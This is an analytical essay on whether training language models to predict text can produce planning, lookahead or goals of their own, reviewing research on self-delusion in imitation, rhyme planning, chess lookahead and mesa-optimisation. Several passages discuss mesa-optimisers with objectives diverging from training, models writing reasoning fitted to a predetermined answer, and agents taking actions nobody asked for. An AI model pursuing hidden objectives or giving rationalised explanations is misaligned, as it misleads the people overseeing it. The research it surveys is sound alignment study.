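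Developers now train some models on the output of others. DeepSeek-AI's 2025 report on R1 describes smaller models that learned to reason at length from about 800,000 examples, most of which a version of R1 had generated. R1's output shaped the smaller models' behaviour, but the developers selected the reasoning examples largely for correct answers and did not reward R1 for its influence on those models. A company would come closer to Krueger's experiment if it released several versions of a chatbot and kept developing whichever best predicted what its own users typed next. A version could then be selected because it had made its users more predictable.

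### Taking one's own words as evidence

A predictor that produces its own input can also make errors unrelated to steering. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who always knew where the prize was and opened that box. The model then has to choose a box without knowing where the prize is. If it picks box 1 at random, it predicts a prize with certainty, because box 1 always held the prize when the expert opened it, even though the correct probability is still one half.

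The model has treated its own choice as if an expert had made it. The expert's choice was evidence of where the prize was because the prize's location caused it, but nothing about the prize caused the model's choice. In the notation of causal inference, the model calculates $P(\text{prize} \mid a)$, the probability of a prize given that it observed choice $a$, when it should calculate $P(\text{prize} \mid do(a))$, the probability given that it made the choice happen. An efference copy gives an animal the information it needs to tell these cases apart. Ortega and colleagues mention the hypothesis that efference copies are why people cannot tickle themselves.

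A model that treats its own actions as an expert's can keep making a bad choice despite repeated failure. Ortega and colleagues simulated a game with five levers, in which the best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model that imitates this expert pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. The loss divides the odds that lever 3 rather than lever 1 is the best by three. But if the model treats its own pull as the expert's, the pull multiplies those odds by six, so they double despite the loss. In one of the published runs, such a model pulled lever 3 in nineteen rounds out of twenty and won five times, although lever 1 was the best. When the model treated its pulls as its own, it was pulling lever 1 almost every time by the end of all three runs.

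Ortega and colleagues argue that language models are open to the same error, since a model's own words enter its context in the same form as everyone else's. They imagine a restaurant chatbot that brings up cheeseburgers and keeps returning to them after a customer has told it twice that the menu is tacos. If developers added a lot of such text to the training data, they say, it would only confirm the old model's biases in the next one. They infer this from the theory and report no experiment testing it. They also expect the error to be small when the context contains plenty of information from outside the model.

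They propose to remove the error during training by letting the model choose and then correcting it towards what an expert would have done at that point. Records alone are not enough, because they do not contain the expert's response to the model's mistakes. Reinforcement learning also exposes the model to its own text during training, so it may teach a model how far to rely on what it has written, but base models don't get this training.

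Laskin's frozen transformer learned new games even though it too imitated records and read its own moves. It could do this because the recorded players began each game knowing no more about the goal than it did, so their moves revealed little that the transformer could not work out from earlier results. Ortega and colleagues would also predict the failure of the version trained on experts, but the experts' lack of exploration is enough to explain that failure.

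Both a steering predictor and a deluded one can become more confident in their forecasts. When the flour program announces 0 because of the effect the announcement will have, shortages really do become rarer. But when the lever model becomes more confident in lever 3, only its forecast changes, and the lever pays out as often as before. So a language model that sticks to something it wrote earlier may just be using its own sentence as evidence, rather than trying to make it true.

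### Whether frozen weights leave only action

A writer on a forum argued in 2026 that a language model with frozen weights should be more inclined than an animal to work around obstacles and to carry on after its task is finished. The writer reasoned that free energy can be reduced by revising one's model or by changing the world, and that a deployed language model is largely limited to the second because it cannot change its weights. The writer conceded that the context allows some adaptation, but thought this weakens as a session grows longer and early instructions lose their influence.

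The argument is wrong about what frozen weights prevent. They stop a language model from making lasting changes to what it expects in general, but the model can still use its context to revise its view of the current situation. The cold creature did this when it revised its belief about its temperature while its expectation of 37 degrees and its trust in the sensor stayed fixed. An animal can likewise accept that a door is locked without any lasting change to its general expectations, and a model can stop predicting text that relies on a file when a tool reports that the file does not exist.

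Another problem with the idea of pressure is that nothing measures the model's error once training is over. A surprising message from a user changes the next prediction, but it doesn't leave an error that the model must act to reduce. Post-training may have given a model a tendency to persist, but then what that training rewarded explains the tendency.

The author also gives a version of the argument that doesn't rely on free energy, in which a context full of things one could act on makes further action a more likely continuation than stopping. The author compares this to a patient with frontal-lobe damage who was already wearing glasses and put on two more pairs, one after the other, because a doctor had laid them in front of him. This version is more plausible, but it makes the behaviour look less like an attempt to fulfil a prediction and more like a habit triggered by whatever is in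 view.

The evidence for either version is thin. The author cites a company that got better results from an agent after replacing most of its sixteen specialised tools with access to a command line. The author takes this to show the benefit of fewer possible actions, but a command line can do more than sixteen specialised tools. The author also proposes a better test, in which researchers would give models the same task and restrictions, vary the tools and the context length, and count the actions nobody asked for. If the count rose with more tools and longer contexts, that would support the claim about full contexts, but it would not show that the models were acting to reduce prediction error.

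## Choosing between "a" and "an": whether predicting the next word requires planning

A language model can choose its words for their effects only if it computes something about what comes after them. In 2020, soon after OpenAI released GPT-3, several people argued online about whether training on next-token prediction would produce this kind of lookahead.

The writer orthonormal had noticed that GPT-3, unlike GPT-2, kept track of a story's plot but could not plan its way to a satisfying ending, and would have been somewhat surprised if GPT-4 had the same problem. John Maxwell then argued that training rewards lookahead. He imagined a rhymed poem about cheeses in which the most likely next word seems to be "orange". Few words rhyme with "orange", so the poem would soon get stuck, but there are many ways to continue from "marigold".

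Maxwell imagined adding beam search to GPT. Beam search extends a text in several ways at once and keeps only the few continuations that are most probable overall. He expected this to make GPT's predictions more accurate by moving some probability from "orange" to "marigold". Training might therefore shift the weights towards doing something like beam search inside the network. He admitted that it might be easier for GPT just to learn which words are easy to rhyme.

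The writer nostalgebraist compared predicting text to predicting the weather, where even the best possible forecasts quickly become less accurate further ahead. People write to tell readers things they could not have guessed, and a model usually doesn't know who is writing or for whom. Its guesses will differ from the real text after a few words, so searching through them would not help much. "Orange" might be the right prediction if the author wanted to show how hard it is to rhyme.

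David Krueger objected that GPT only has to match the probability of the next token given the text so far. That probability already takes every possible continuation into account, so a model that has it cannot improve its prediction by looking ahead. Another participant thought that GPT must look ahead very often, perhaps always, because even the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word.

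### An apple, an orange or a pear

Suppose a text reads "From the bowl she took", and the author will continue with an article and one of three nouns. Given everything earlier in the text, the noun is "apple" with probability 0.5, "orange" with 0.2 and "pear" with 0.3. The right probability for "an" is then

$$P(\text{an}) = \sum_{n} P(n)\,P(\text{an} \mid n) = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7$$

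An ideal predictor assigns "an" a probability of exactly 0.7. Krueger and nostalgebraist were right that sampling many continuations from it and counting them would give the same number, since 70% of them would begin with "an".

If the sentence is very common, a real network could reach 0.7 by learning how often "an" follows these words, without computing anything about fruit. If the sentence is new, a rule based only on the general frequency of the two articles might give "an" a probability of 0.2. The average loss at this position would then be $-0.7\ln 0.2 - 0.3\ln 0.8 = 1.19$, compared with 0.61 for the right probability. To get the lower loss, the network has to use clues in the text about the noun, such as the bowl having come from an orchard. Training therefore rewards the network for computing something about a word it has not reached yet, as Maxwell thought.

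Krueger and nostalgebraist described the output of a perfect predictor, whereas Maxwell asked how an imperfect one produces its output. Krueger allowed that a network might need something like beam search to estimate the probability in a single pass. But nostalgebraist doubted that a network would divide the work between a good predictor and a separate search that improves on it, since the search would use many weights for a small benefit. Only experiments on trained networks can show whether they divide the work this way.

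### Work done for later tokens

It is easy to assume that next-token training judges the computation at each word only by the prediction that immediately follows. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, explain why this is wrong. Through attention, later positions in the text use what the network computed at earlier ones, so an error at a later position also changes how the network handles earlier words. If $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as the network uses them at position $i$, the direction of each training step depends on

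$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell = \sum_{i}\sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

The terms with $j > i$ reward work at one position for helping at a later one.

Wu and colleagues contrast two ways this help could arise. In pre-caching, the network computes something because it will be useful later, even though it is useless for the present prediction. On the breadcrumbs hypothesis, whatever is most useful for the present prediction also happens to be useful later. To distinguish the two, they trained "myopic" networks, removing the terms with $j > i$ so that training did not reward pre-caching.

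They first built an artificial task that a small network could hardly do without pre-caching. Each position supplies a random number $x$, and the correct answer is usually $x$ itself, but sometimes the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. A two-layer network does best if it computes each sine when the number arrives and adds the sines up when the sum is needed. Networks with ordinary training learned to do this even when the sum was the right answer only 1% of the time and about 90% of the stored sines were never needed. In that case their error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for a program that always answers zero.

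Ordinary text gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained several copies of a small GPT-2 from scratch. The normal copy reached a loss of 3.28, the myopic copy 3.40, and a third copy, which could use only the current token and its position, 5.33. The myopic copy therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text. A network that was given the normal copy's stored results and could use all its computation for the present token reached 3.26, so the normal copy was losing very little accuracy on the present token by preparing for later ones. In other models, with up to 2.8 billion weights, pre-caching mattered more as the models grew.

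A network can look ahead without doing any work purely for later tokens, so the small difference on ordinary text isn't evidence against lookahead. In the fruit example, the network needs to work out the likely noun at "took" in order to predict the article. Myopic training would reward that computation too, and the result could then help predict the noun itself.

More recent work on Gemma 2, a language model from Google, also favours the breadcrumbs explanation. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) trained a simple linear map on the model's internal state to predict tokens up to five places ahead. Features that came from pre-caching contributed less to these predictions than those that served the present token. This result is an average over general text, though, so it could miss planning that happens only in special kinds of writing.

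How far ahead a network computes also seems to depend on its task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports tests of models trained on artificial grammars and path-finding problems. On the grammars, the computation before the first output token related mainly to the next few tokens. On long path-finding problems, it contained a comparatively large amount of information about tokens further ahead, even in models trained only to predict the next one. This fits the comparison with the weather, since a route constrains its later steps much more than the start of a sentence constrains its end.

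### Lookahead in a chess network

Lookahead is easier to recognise in chess, because researchers know which future moves matter. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a program that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. They examined the network without the search. In a single pass over the board position, it gives a probability for every legal move. The network is a transformer that processes the 64 squares in place of tokens. But it learned from chess rather than text, each square can draw on all the others, and, unlike a language model, it does not take its own output as input.

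In one of the puzzles Jenner and colleagues used, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, it should represent h4 as important while it is still choosing the knight move. To test this, they ran the network on such puzzles and replaced its internal numbers for one square with numbers from a slightly altered board. When they did this in the tenth layer for the square where the third move would land, the odds of the correct first move fell by an amount that would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Among the other squares, leaving out the altered square and the first move's landing square, the largest average effect would take 50% down only to about 37%.

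They also found a part of the attention mechanism that often carried information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. The strength of this connection is one number among about 1.5 million. Setting it to zero would have reduced a 50% probability to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple program that read the network's internal state could identify the best third move 92% of the time.

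For these results, the researchers chose positions where lookahead was likely, keeping only the 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. The effects were smaller when the first two moves landed on different squares. The researchers present the results as proof that a network can learn lookahead and do not claim that Leela uses it in every position. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and found that the network could process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, although this varied greatly between positions.

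Lookahead does not always determine the move, either. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on puzzles it calls "forgotten" to find out whether lookahead fails on them or works but is overridden by something else in the network. It concludes that learned priors override it. Finding a representation of the future inside a network therefore does not show that the network acts on it.

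When lookahead determines the move, Leela comes close to meeting the working definition of an agent in chess, since it selects a move because of where the move leads. This doesn't contradict nostalgebraist, who contrasted language with chess because chess often has an objectively correct move. It also doesn't affect the objective argument, which is about networks trained to predict text.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

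Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They asked the model for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In its summary of the study, Anthropic says its researchers had guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought.

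The researchers built a more readable substitute for part of the network, made of millions of features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features in the original model, it tended to write a different line ending in "habit", such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". The change affected the earlier words as well as the last one. In the original line, the "rabbit" features had helped to produce "like", which sets up a comparison with an animal.

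Lindsey and colleagues also inserted a word that did not belong. When they activated a feature for "green" at the line break, the model wrote lines that ended naturally on "green". Activating it at other words had no effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line on the inserted word 70% of the time. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", which the model continued without the intervention as "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but does not rhyme. This suggests that the inserted word controlled the line even at the expense of the rhyme, although such a strong intervention might also have overridden an aim to rhyme.

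The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either the model does not always plan or their method misses some plans. They say the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that the published examples are successes. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been post-trained, so the study cannot show that prediction alone produces planning.

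### Base models and the return of "a" and "an"

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 open models from four families, both base and post-trained, with 1 to 32 billion weights. It distinguishes two stages of planning. In forward planning, the model represents a later word before reaching it, and in backward planning it uses that representation to choose the words in between.

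Their method is simpler than Anthropic's. They averaged a model's internal state over many lines ending in words like "pain", did the same for words like "sick", and took the difference. Adding this difference at the end of one line made the model rhyme the next line with the other sound. For example, Gemma 2 completed a couplet about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", which differs from the third word on, well before the rhyme.

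To check that the middle of a line prepared for its ending, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing word without seeing what it should rhyme with. Every model still produced the original rhyme more often than chance, and after steering, the models tended to fill in a word with the new rhyme. Steered rhyming fell short of normal rhyming only in the models that rhymed worst to begin with.

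Maar and colleagues then ran the experiment that the 2020 example suggests. They wrote questions whose answers were nouns that take different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart", and steered the models from one noun towards the other at the end of the question. The models changed their answers, and in all 23 the balance between "a" and "an" shifted towards the article that fits the new noun before the noun appeared. The effect on neutral questions was stronger in models with post-training, but base models showed it too. So training on prediction alone can make a network compute a noun in advance and fit the article to it.

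The location of the rhyme plan is less clear. At the last word of a line, the difference between "pain" and "sick" may only reflect the sounds the model has just read. Steering there could change the model's record of how the first line ended, leaving it to find a rhyme later. The changes in the middle of the second line would still be evidence of planning, but they would not show that the model had a plan before it began the line. Steering at the line break is better evidence for that. Among the models Maar and colleagues tested, it had a pronounced effect only in two sizes of Gemma. Ma and Rui's *Where's the Plan?* reports a similar pattern. They could read the coming rhyme from the internal state at the line break in all three model families they studied, but only the 27-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 relied on that information to produce the rhyme.

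These results can be explained without beam search, because a network can represent "rabbit" and let it influence the next few words without trying out whole lines and comparing them. Maar and colleagues discuss the objection that a system which spends the same time on every token cannot be reasoning in a principled way. They answer that rhyming needs only limited, heuristic planning, and that people also plan their speech despite having a limited general ability to plan. The rhyme experiments also cover a shorter span of text than either of the predictions from 2020. In the cheese poem, the model would have to avoid ending a line on "orange" because the next line would be hard to rhyme, and the ending of a story may be thousands of words away.

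### Planning a sentence and planning an effect

Someone who says "There's an adder by your foot" chooses "an" because "adder" comes next, but she chooses the whole sentence because she expects it to make you move your foot. The experiments on language models are evidence of the first kind of choice. The models worked towards a word in their own text, which they could have done without representing a reader or anything a reader might do. Krueger made a similar distinction in 2020. He saw no real need to worry about internal lookahead until it began to include things outside the intended software environment, such as hardware or people.

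Sometimes the word or answer a model is working towards is further away than a rhyme. Maar and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer and the models wrote out reasoning that led to it. They infer that the answer was in place before the reasoning began. Such reasoning could badly mislead a reader even if the model doesn't intend it to, because the model may only be writing an explanation that fits the answer it already has.

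Even planning a sentence may be a way of predicting what someone else would write. Poets choose the middle of a line to suit the rhyme, so a network that predicts their lines well has to take the likely rhyme into account when it predicts the middle, whether or not it has any aim of its own. The fruit example shows how predicting a word can differ from pursuing a purpose. A speaker who has decided to mention the apple always says "an", whereas the predictor gives "an" a probability of 70%. If the random draw produces "a", the predictor continues with "pear", the only one of the three nouns that fits. If the speaker said "a" by mistake, she could still mention the apple by saying "a ripe apple".

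Researchers could test this by forcing the wrong article on a model, such as "a" when it was about to write "an apple", and counting how often it still uses the noun by adding a word first, as in "a ripe apple". A good predictor would sometimes do this too, because people do. But if a model did it much more often than human writers who had just written "a", that would be harder to explain as prediction.

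The results on base models matter most for the objective argument. The "a" and "an" experiment refutes one reason for thinking that prediction cannot produce goals, which is that a network trained to predict the next token seems to have no use for anything beyond that token. Prediction may still be unable to produce goals, since a network can represent a word it is likely to write without preferring any state of the world.

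Maxwell worried that a network which had learned lookahead for text might reuse it to plan in other domains. In the chess network, attention patterns that follow the moves of particular pieces seem to help work out the consequences of a future move, and they would probably have little use outside chess. Maar and colleagues traced the rhyme plan in one version of Gemma 2 mainly to two small parts of the attention mechanism, which accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect of steering in four couplets. These parts contributed little when the model answered questions, where a different part seemed to matter most. The evidence points more to several specialised mechanisms for looking ahead than to a general planner, but it comes from a few models and two simple tasks.

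## A transformer that runs an optimiser inside itself

A network can prepare the word "rabbit" in advance without comparing it with other candidates. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "optimiser" for a system that does compare options, searching internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights for ones with a low loss. If it produces a network that is also an optimiser, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimiser, the training objective the base objective, and the objective inside the network the mesa-objective.

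The definition concerns how a system works rather than what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do this, because its designer did the searching. Similarly, a network with a very low loss may just be applying rules that training found. Hubinger and colleagues also warn against picturing a mesa-optimiser as a second agent inside the network, since the term describes the whole network when the algorithm it runs is a search.

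If training for prediction can produce a mesa-optimiser, it can produce something with an objective of its own. That would cast doubt on the second premise of the objective argument, though how much depends on what the mesa-optimiser's objective is about.

### When training might produce one

Training can store good responses in the weights as rules of thumb, or it can produce a network that searches for a good response each time it runs. A few rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so search is unnecessary there. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to become more useful as situations become more varied, and they sketch the reason with a formula.

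Suppose a network faces $K$ kinds of situation, each of which needs a different response. We can measure search in bits, where one bit halves the number of options left. Training can supply $P$ bits in total. It costs $f(x)$ of them to build a network that can do $x$ bits of search for itself, and training has to divide the remainder among the $K$ situations. Each situation then gets

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{K} + x$$

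The $x$ is not divided by $K$, because the network can apply its whole ability to whichever situation it is in. Hubinger and colleagues leave $f$ open. If $f(x) = x^2$ and $P = 100$, then with two kinds of situation the best $x$ is 1, and training directly supplies the other 49.5 of the 50.5 bits. With ten kinds, the best $x$ is 5 out of 12.5 bits. With twenty, it is 10, and training uses all of $P$ to make the network search. Hubinger and colleagues call their model a toy model with questionable assumptions.

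They also expect search to arise because training tends to favour simple networks. A general method for solving mazes can be much shorter to specify than every turn of one long maze, so training on a single maze might produce a network that can solve any maze. Limits on computing time favour stored rules instead, because looking up a rule is faster than searching. Gradient descent may also fail to reach a search algorithm, because it improves a network in small steps and half a search algorithm may be useless.

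### Why its objective may differ from the training loss

Training adjusts a network according to its outputs, and several objectives can lead to the same outputs. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a program that is rewarded for reaching the door of a maze, where every door in training is red. The program may learn to look for doors or for red things, and nobody could tell which until it was tried in a maze with a blue door.

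Sometimes the wrong objective is also easier to use. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but a child avoids stubbing her toe because it hurts, not because an injury might slightly reduce her chances of having children twenty years later. Caring about pain directly saves her a calculation that she probably couldn't do. Training may likewise favour an objective that usually agrees with the base objective and is easier to pursue. In new circumstances, pursuing that objective can stop serving the base objective, as when people decide not to have children.

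Hubinger and colleagues gave no example of a mesa-optimiser that had arisen by itself in a trained network. They thought that producing one with 2019 systems would probably require an artificial set-up designed for the purpose. Three years later, two groups studying in-context learning built set-ups of roughly this kind.

### A learning step in one layer of attention

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, and Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, trained small transformers on the same kind of task. Each context contained pairs $(x, y)$ that all followed one hidden linear rule, then a new $x$ whose $y$ the network had to predict. The rule multiplied each number in $x$ by a hidden weight and added up the results. Every context had a new rule, so a network could not succeed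 by memorising one.

An ordinary program could learn the rule by gradient descent. With $N$ pairs and a current guess $w$ at the hidden weights, its squared error is

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$$

The gradient of this error, which is the direction in which it rises fastest, is $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i$. If the program starts from $w = 0$, the gradient is $-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$. A step of size $r$ in the opposite direction gives $w_1 = \frac{r}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$. The program's prediction for a new input $x_q$ is then

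$$\hat{y} = w_1 \cdot x_q = \frac{r}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q)$$

A layer of attention can compute the same sum. Each position in the context supplies two lists of numbers, a key and a value, and the position that makes the prediction supplies a query. The layer multiplies each value by the match between its key and the query, and adds up the results. In linear attention the match is the dot product of the key and the query, which is $x_i \cdot x_q$ if the keys are the $x_i$ and the query is $x_q$. (Most language models use softmax attention, which first turns the matches into positive numbers that add up to 1.) If the values are the $y_i$ and the layer scales the total by $r/N$, its output is exactly the prediction after one gradient step.

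With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a step size of 0.4 and the query 3, gradient descent moves the inner weight from 0 to $0.2 \times (2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) = 2$ and predicts 6. The attention layer multiplies the query by each of the two keys, which gives 3 and 6, and then computes $0.2 \times (2 \times 3 + 4 \times 6) = 6$. This is the same answer, reached without computing the inner weight explicitly. If the pairs are (1, 3) and (2, 6) instead, the same layer predicts 9 with the same frozen weights.

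The step size is part of those frozen weights, so it may not suit every context. The pairs (3, 6) and (4, 8) also follow the rule "double it", but for them a step size of 0.4 overshoots to an inner weight of 10 instead of 2, and the layer predicts 30.

Several layers can take several steps, one per layer. With a step size of 0.2, the first layer reaches an inner weight of 1 on the original pairs. It can then subtract that weight's predictions from the two values of $y$, leaving 1 and 2. The second layer fits these remainders and adds 0.5 to the inner weight, and the third adds 0.25. Each layer brings the inner weight closer to 2 by changing the data in the context, while the network's own weights stay the same.

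### What trained networks turned out to do

This derivation shows only that a layer could learn in this way. To test whether training leads to it, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on contexts of ten pairs. They built a second layer by hand from the formula, using the best step size they could find, and compared the two on 10,000 new tasks. The two layers made almost the same predictions, and their predictions changed in almost the same way when the new $x$ changed.

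Two different methods can give the same answers, so the researchers also compared the layers in other ways. They averaged the trained and handmade weights, after correcting for scale, and the averaged layer did as well as either. On larger inputs than those used in training, both layers made equally large errors, much as the layer in the example did when it predicted 30. When the researchers applied each layer fifty times in a row with a slightly smaller step, the errors fell together. This is unusually good evidence of how a trained network works, though this one is tiny. A gradient step may also be the best such a layer can do, which *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) presents as a theorem.

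Von Oswald's larger transformers, with two or more layers, outperformed plain gradient descent and closely matched a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps. Akyürek and colleagues trained a transformer with sixteen layers and softmax attention. Its predictions were closest to those of ordinary least squares, a method that solves directly for the weights with the smallest squared error, and matched those of a single gradient step much less closely. The best-matching method also depended on the number of layers and the noise in the data. These experiments are therefore stronger evidence that transformers can learn to fit a rule to examples than that they always do so by gradient descent.

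The researchers had trained all these networks on exactly the kind of task they tested. In the later *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers only to predict the next element of a sequence. Each element was a list of numbers that a hidden rule produced from the previous element, with some noise, and every sequence had its own rule. The first layer learned to pair each element with the one before it, and later layers fitted a rule to these examples. As the context grew, the errors of transformers with three and seven layers fell almost exactly as they did for three and seven steps, respectively, of an optimisation algorithm that the researchers had worked out in advance.

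The researchers then gave these transformers pairs of $x$ and $y$, which had not appeared in training. The transformers improved with more examples, but less than they could have. Their first layer still joined every element to the one before, so it also paired each $y$ with the $x$ of the next example, although no rule connected them. As with the red doors, the network kept doing what had been exactly right in training. It fitted every neighbouring pair, although only half the pairs now mattered.

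Von Oswald and colleagues call their result a "concrete toy model" of mesa-optimisation and say that it needs more study outside such controlled settings.

### The dispute about large language models

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue that the 2022 experiments support only the claim that some set of weights can make a transformer perform gradient descent, not that training on natural text leads to such weights.

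Some of their objections concern the handmade weights. In a model as wide as Meta's language model LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the weights that produce keys and queries would have to be zero, but the real model has far fewer weights near zero. Another language model, GPT-J, kept its ability to learn from examples over a long stretch of training in which its weights changed steadily. But many different sets of weights can carry out the same calculation, so these objections count more against one construction than against the general idea.

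Their objection about order is more serious. The formula for a gradient step is a sum over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B the same eight labelled news items in ten different orders, and its predictions varied considerably, more than when they trained the model on the examples with methods that can be sensitive to order. This rules out an exact match with the formula, but not a less tidy optimiser. The 2023 transformers should be sensitive to order too, since moving an example changes which false pairs the first layer creates.

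Shen and colleagues also compared learning from context with fine-tuning, in which gradient descent changes the model's weights. The ten most probable tokens overlapped less between the two methods than between two runs of in-context learning with the examples in different orders. Fine-tuning also needed far more data, reaching 42% accuracy on the news task with eight examples and 69% with 512. They suggest that a model may use the examples mainly to recognise the task and then rely on what it already knows, much as a person who sees one headline labelled "sport" and another labelled "business" already knows what the labels mean.

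This is strong evidence that learning from context differs from fine-tuning the whole model, but weaker evidence against a small optimiser somewhere inside it. Shen and colleagues tried to test for such an optimiser by fine-tuning only part of one layer, where earlier work suggested it might be, but they could not check every part of the model.

The dispute was still open in 2026. *Context Collapse*, a 2026 review, lists the imitation of gradient descent as one of several theories of in-context learning. Another is that a model averages over the hypotheses that fit its context. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extends the gradient-descent account to softmax attention and classification, but the "may" in its title leaves open whether transformers learn this way.

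*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) connects in-context learning to reinforcement learning. It considers prompts that contain earlier attempts at a task with a score for each, and proves that attention can combine the attempts in proportion to their scores, much as a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm would. The match is exact only under simplifying conditions. In tests on several large language models, outputs shifted towards the high-scoring attempts, and attention to an attempt correlated strongly with its score. These results fit the theory, but they would also fit the simpler explanation that the models learned from ordinary text that people imitate work with good marks.

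### An objective about the examples

Even if some language models do work like von Oswald's transformers, it is debatable whether they would be mesa-optimisers by the 2019 definition. We can read the formula for a single layer as a weighted vote rather than a search, with examples that resemble the new input counting for more. Von Oswald and colleagues accept this reading for one layer but think it is too limited for deeper networks, where each layer works on the errors left by the previous one. Even in those networks, the layers take steps that reduce the squared error without necessarily computing it, so it is unclear whether the objective is "explicitly represented". Hubinger and colleagues admit that no general and precise definition of an optimiser exists.

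What the network optimises matters more for agency. Let $x$ be the number of hours someone heats a room and $y$ the rise in temperature in degrees. Given the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the network predicts that 3 hours of heating would warm the room by 6 degrees. It does this by adjusting an inner weight to fit two past measurements, which its output cannot change. It would predict 6 whether the people in the room were too cold or too hot.

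Someone who wanted a rise of 10 degrees could use the learned rule to choose five hours of heating. The network has the rule but no preference for 10 over 6. In active inference terms, it has learned something like table B, which records what leads to what, and nothing like table C, which records preferred outcomes. It doesn't select its prediction for the effects the prediction will have, so it isn't an agent under the working definition.

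Von Oswald and colleagues end their 2023 paper by suggesting that training for prediction might be enough to build the "predictive processing backbone of an intelligent system". They may well be right, but the creature that kept itself at 37 degrees needed a firm expectation that its temperature would be 37 degrees as well as a backbone of this kind.

Kaneko and Baldwin's models come a little closer to having a preference, because the scores in the prompt rank possible outputs. But whoever writes the prompt supplies the scores, and the theory implies that if she scored the worst attempts highest, the outputs would shift towards those attempts.

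The regression experiments refute the objective argument if a goal can be any objective that a network works towards internally, because the 2023 transformers acquired one from being trained only to predict. A defender of the argument can reply that an agent must have goals about the world, and that fitting a line to examples is not one.

### What a goal about the world would take

The regression data contained no actions and nobody for whom one result was better than another, so those experiments could not have revealed a goal about the world. To look for one, researchers would need a different setting, such as a base model continuing stories in which someone decides how long to heat a room. They could search the model's internal state for a quantity that ranks temperatures. If they changed that quantity to favour a higher temperature and the characters then chose longer heating, the quantity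 would at least influence the decision. If the chosen heating time also halved when a story mentioned a boiler twice as powerful, the decision would also depend on the heating's effect.

Even this would not be enough, because the model may only be predicting sensible people, who choose their heating the same way. The preference would have to appear in many stories, including ones whose narrator likes the cold, and it would have to make the model's predictions worse. A model that gave up accuracy to make rooms warmer in every story would be hard to describe as just a predictor. To count as a goal about real rooms, the preference would also have to affect what the model wrote when its output controlled a real boiler.

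The best reason to expect prediction alone to produce such a goal is that people wrote the text, and people pursue goals. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting human behaviour might require a process similar to human judgement, "complete with internal motives for making one decision over another". A network with such a process could reuse it to make its own decisions. The training text is also extremely varied, and in their model, variety favours search. Once a network searches, training constrains its objective only through its outputs, so an objective about the world could survive as long as the predictions stayed good.

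On the other side, a transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to choose each token, and developers spend vastly more computation on training than on any one answer. Hubinger and colleagues expect both conditions to favour stored rules over search. (A model that writes out its reasoning escapes the first limit to some extent, because it can store intermediate results in its context.)

A more basic difficulty is that a preference about the world doesn't help a network in pretraining, where the network's outputs never change the text that follows, and it makes any prediction it affects less accurate. Suppose one of two possible words has a true probability of 0.5, and the preference raises the model's estimate to 0.6. The average loss at that point rises by about 0.02, and gradient descent will tend to weaken whatever caused the increase. It wouldn't weaken a preference that never affected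 a prediction, but nothing in training would have favoured such a preference in the first place.

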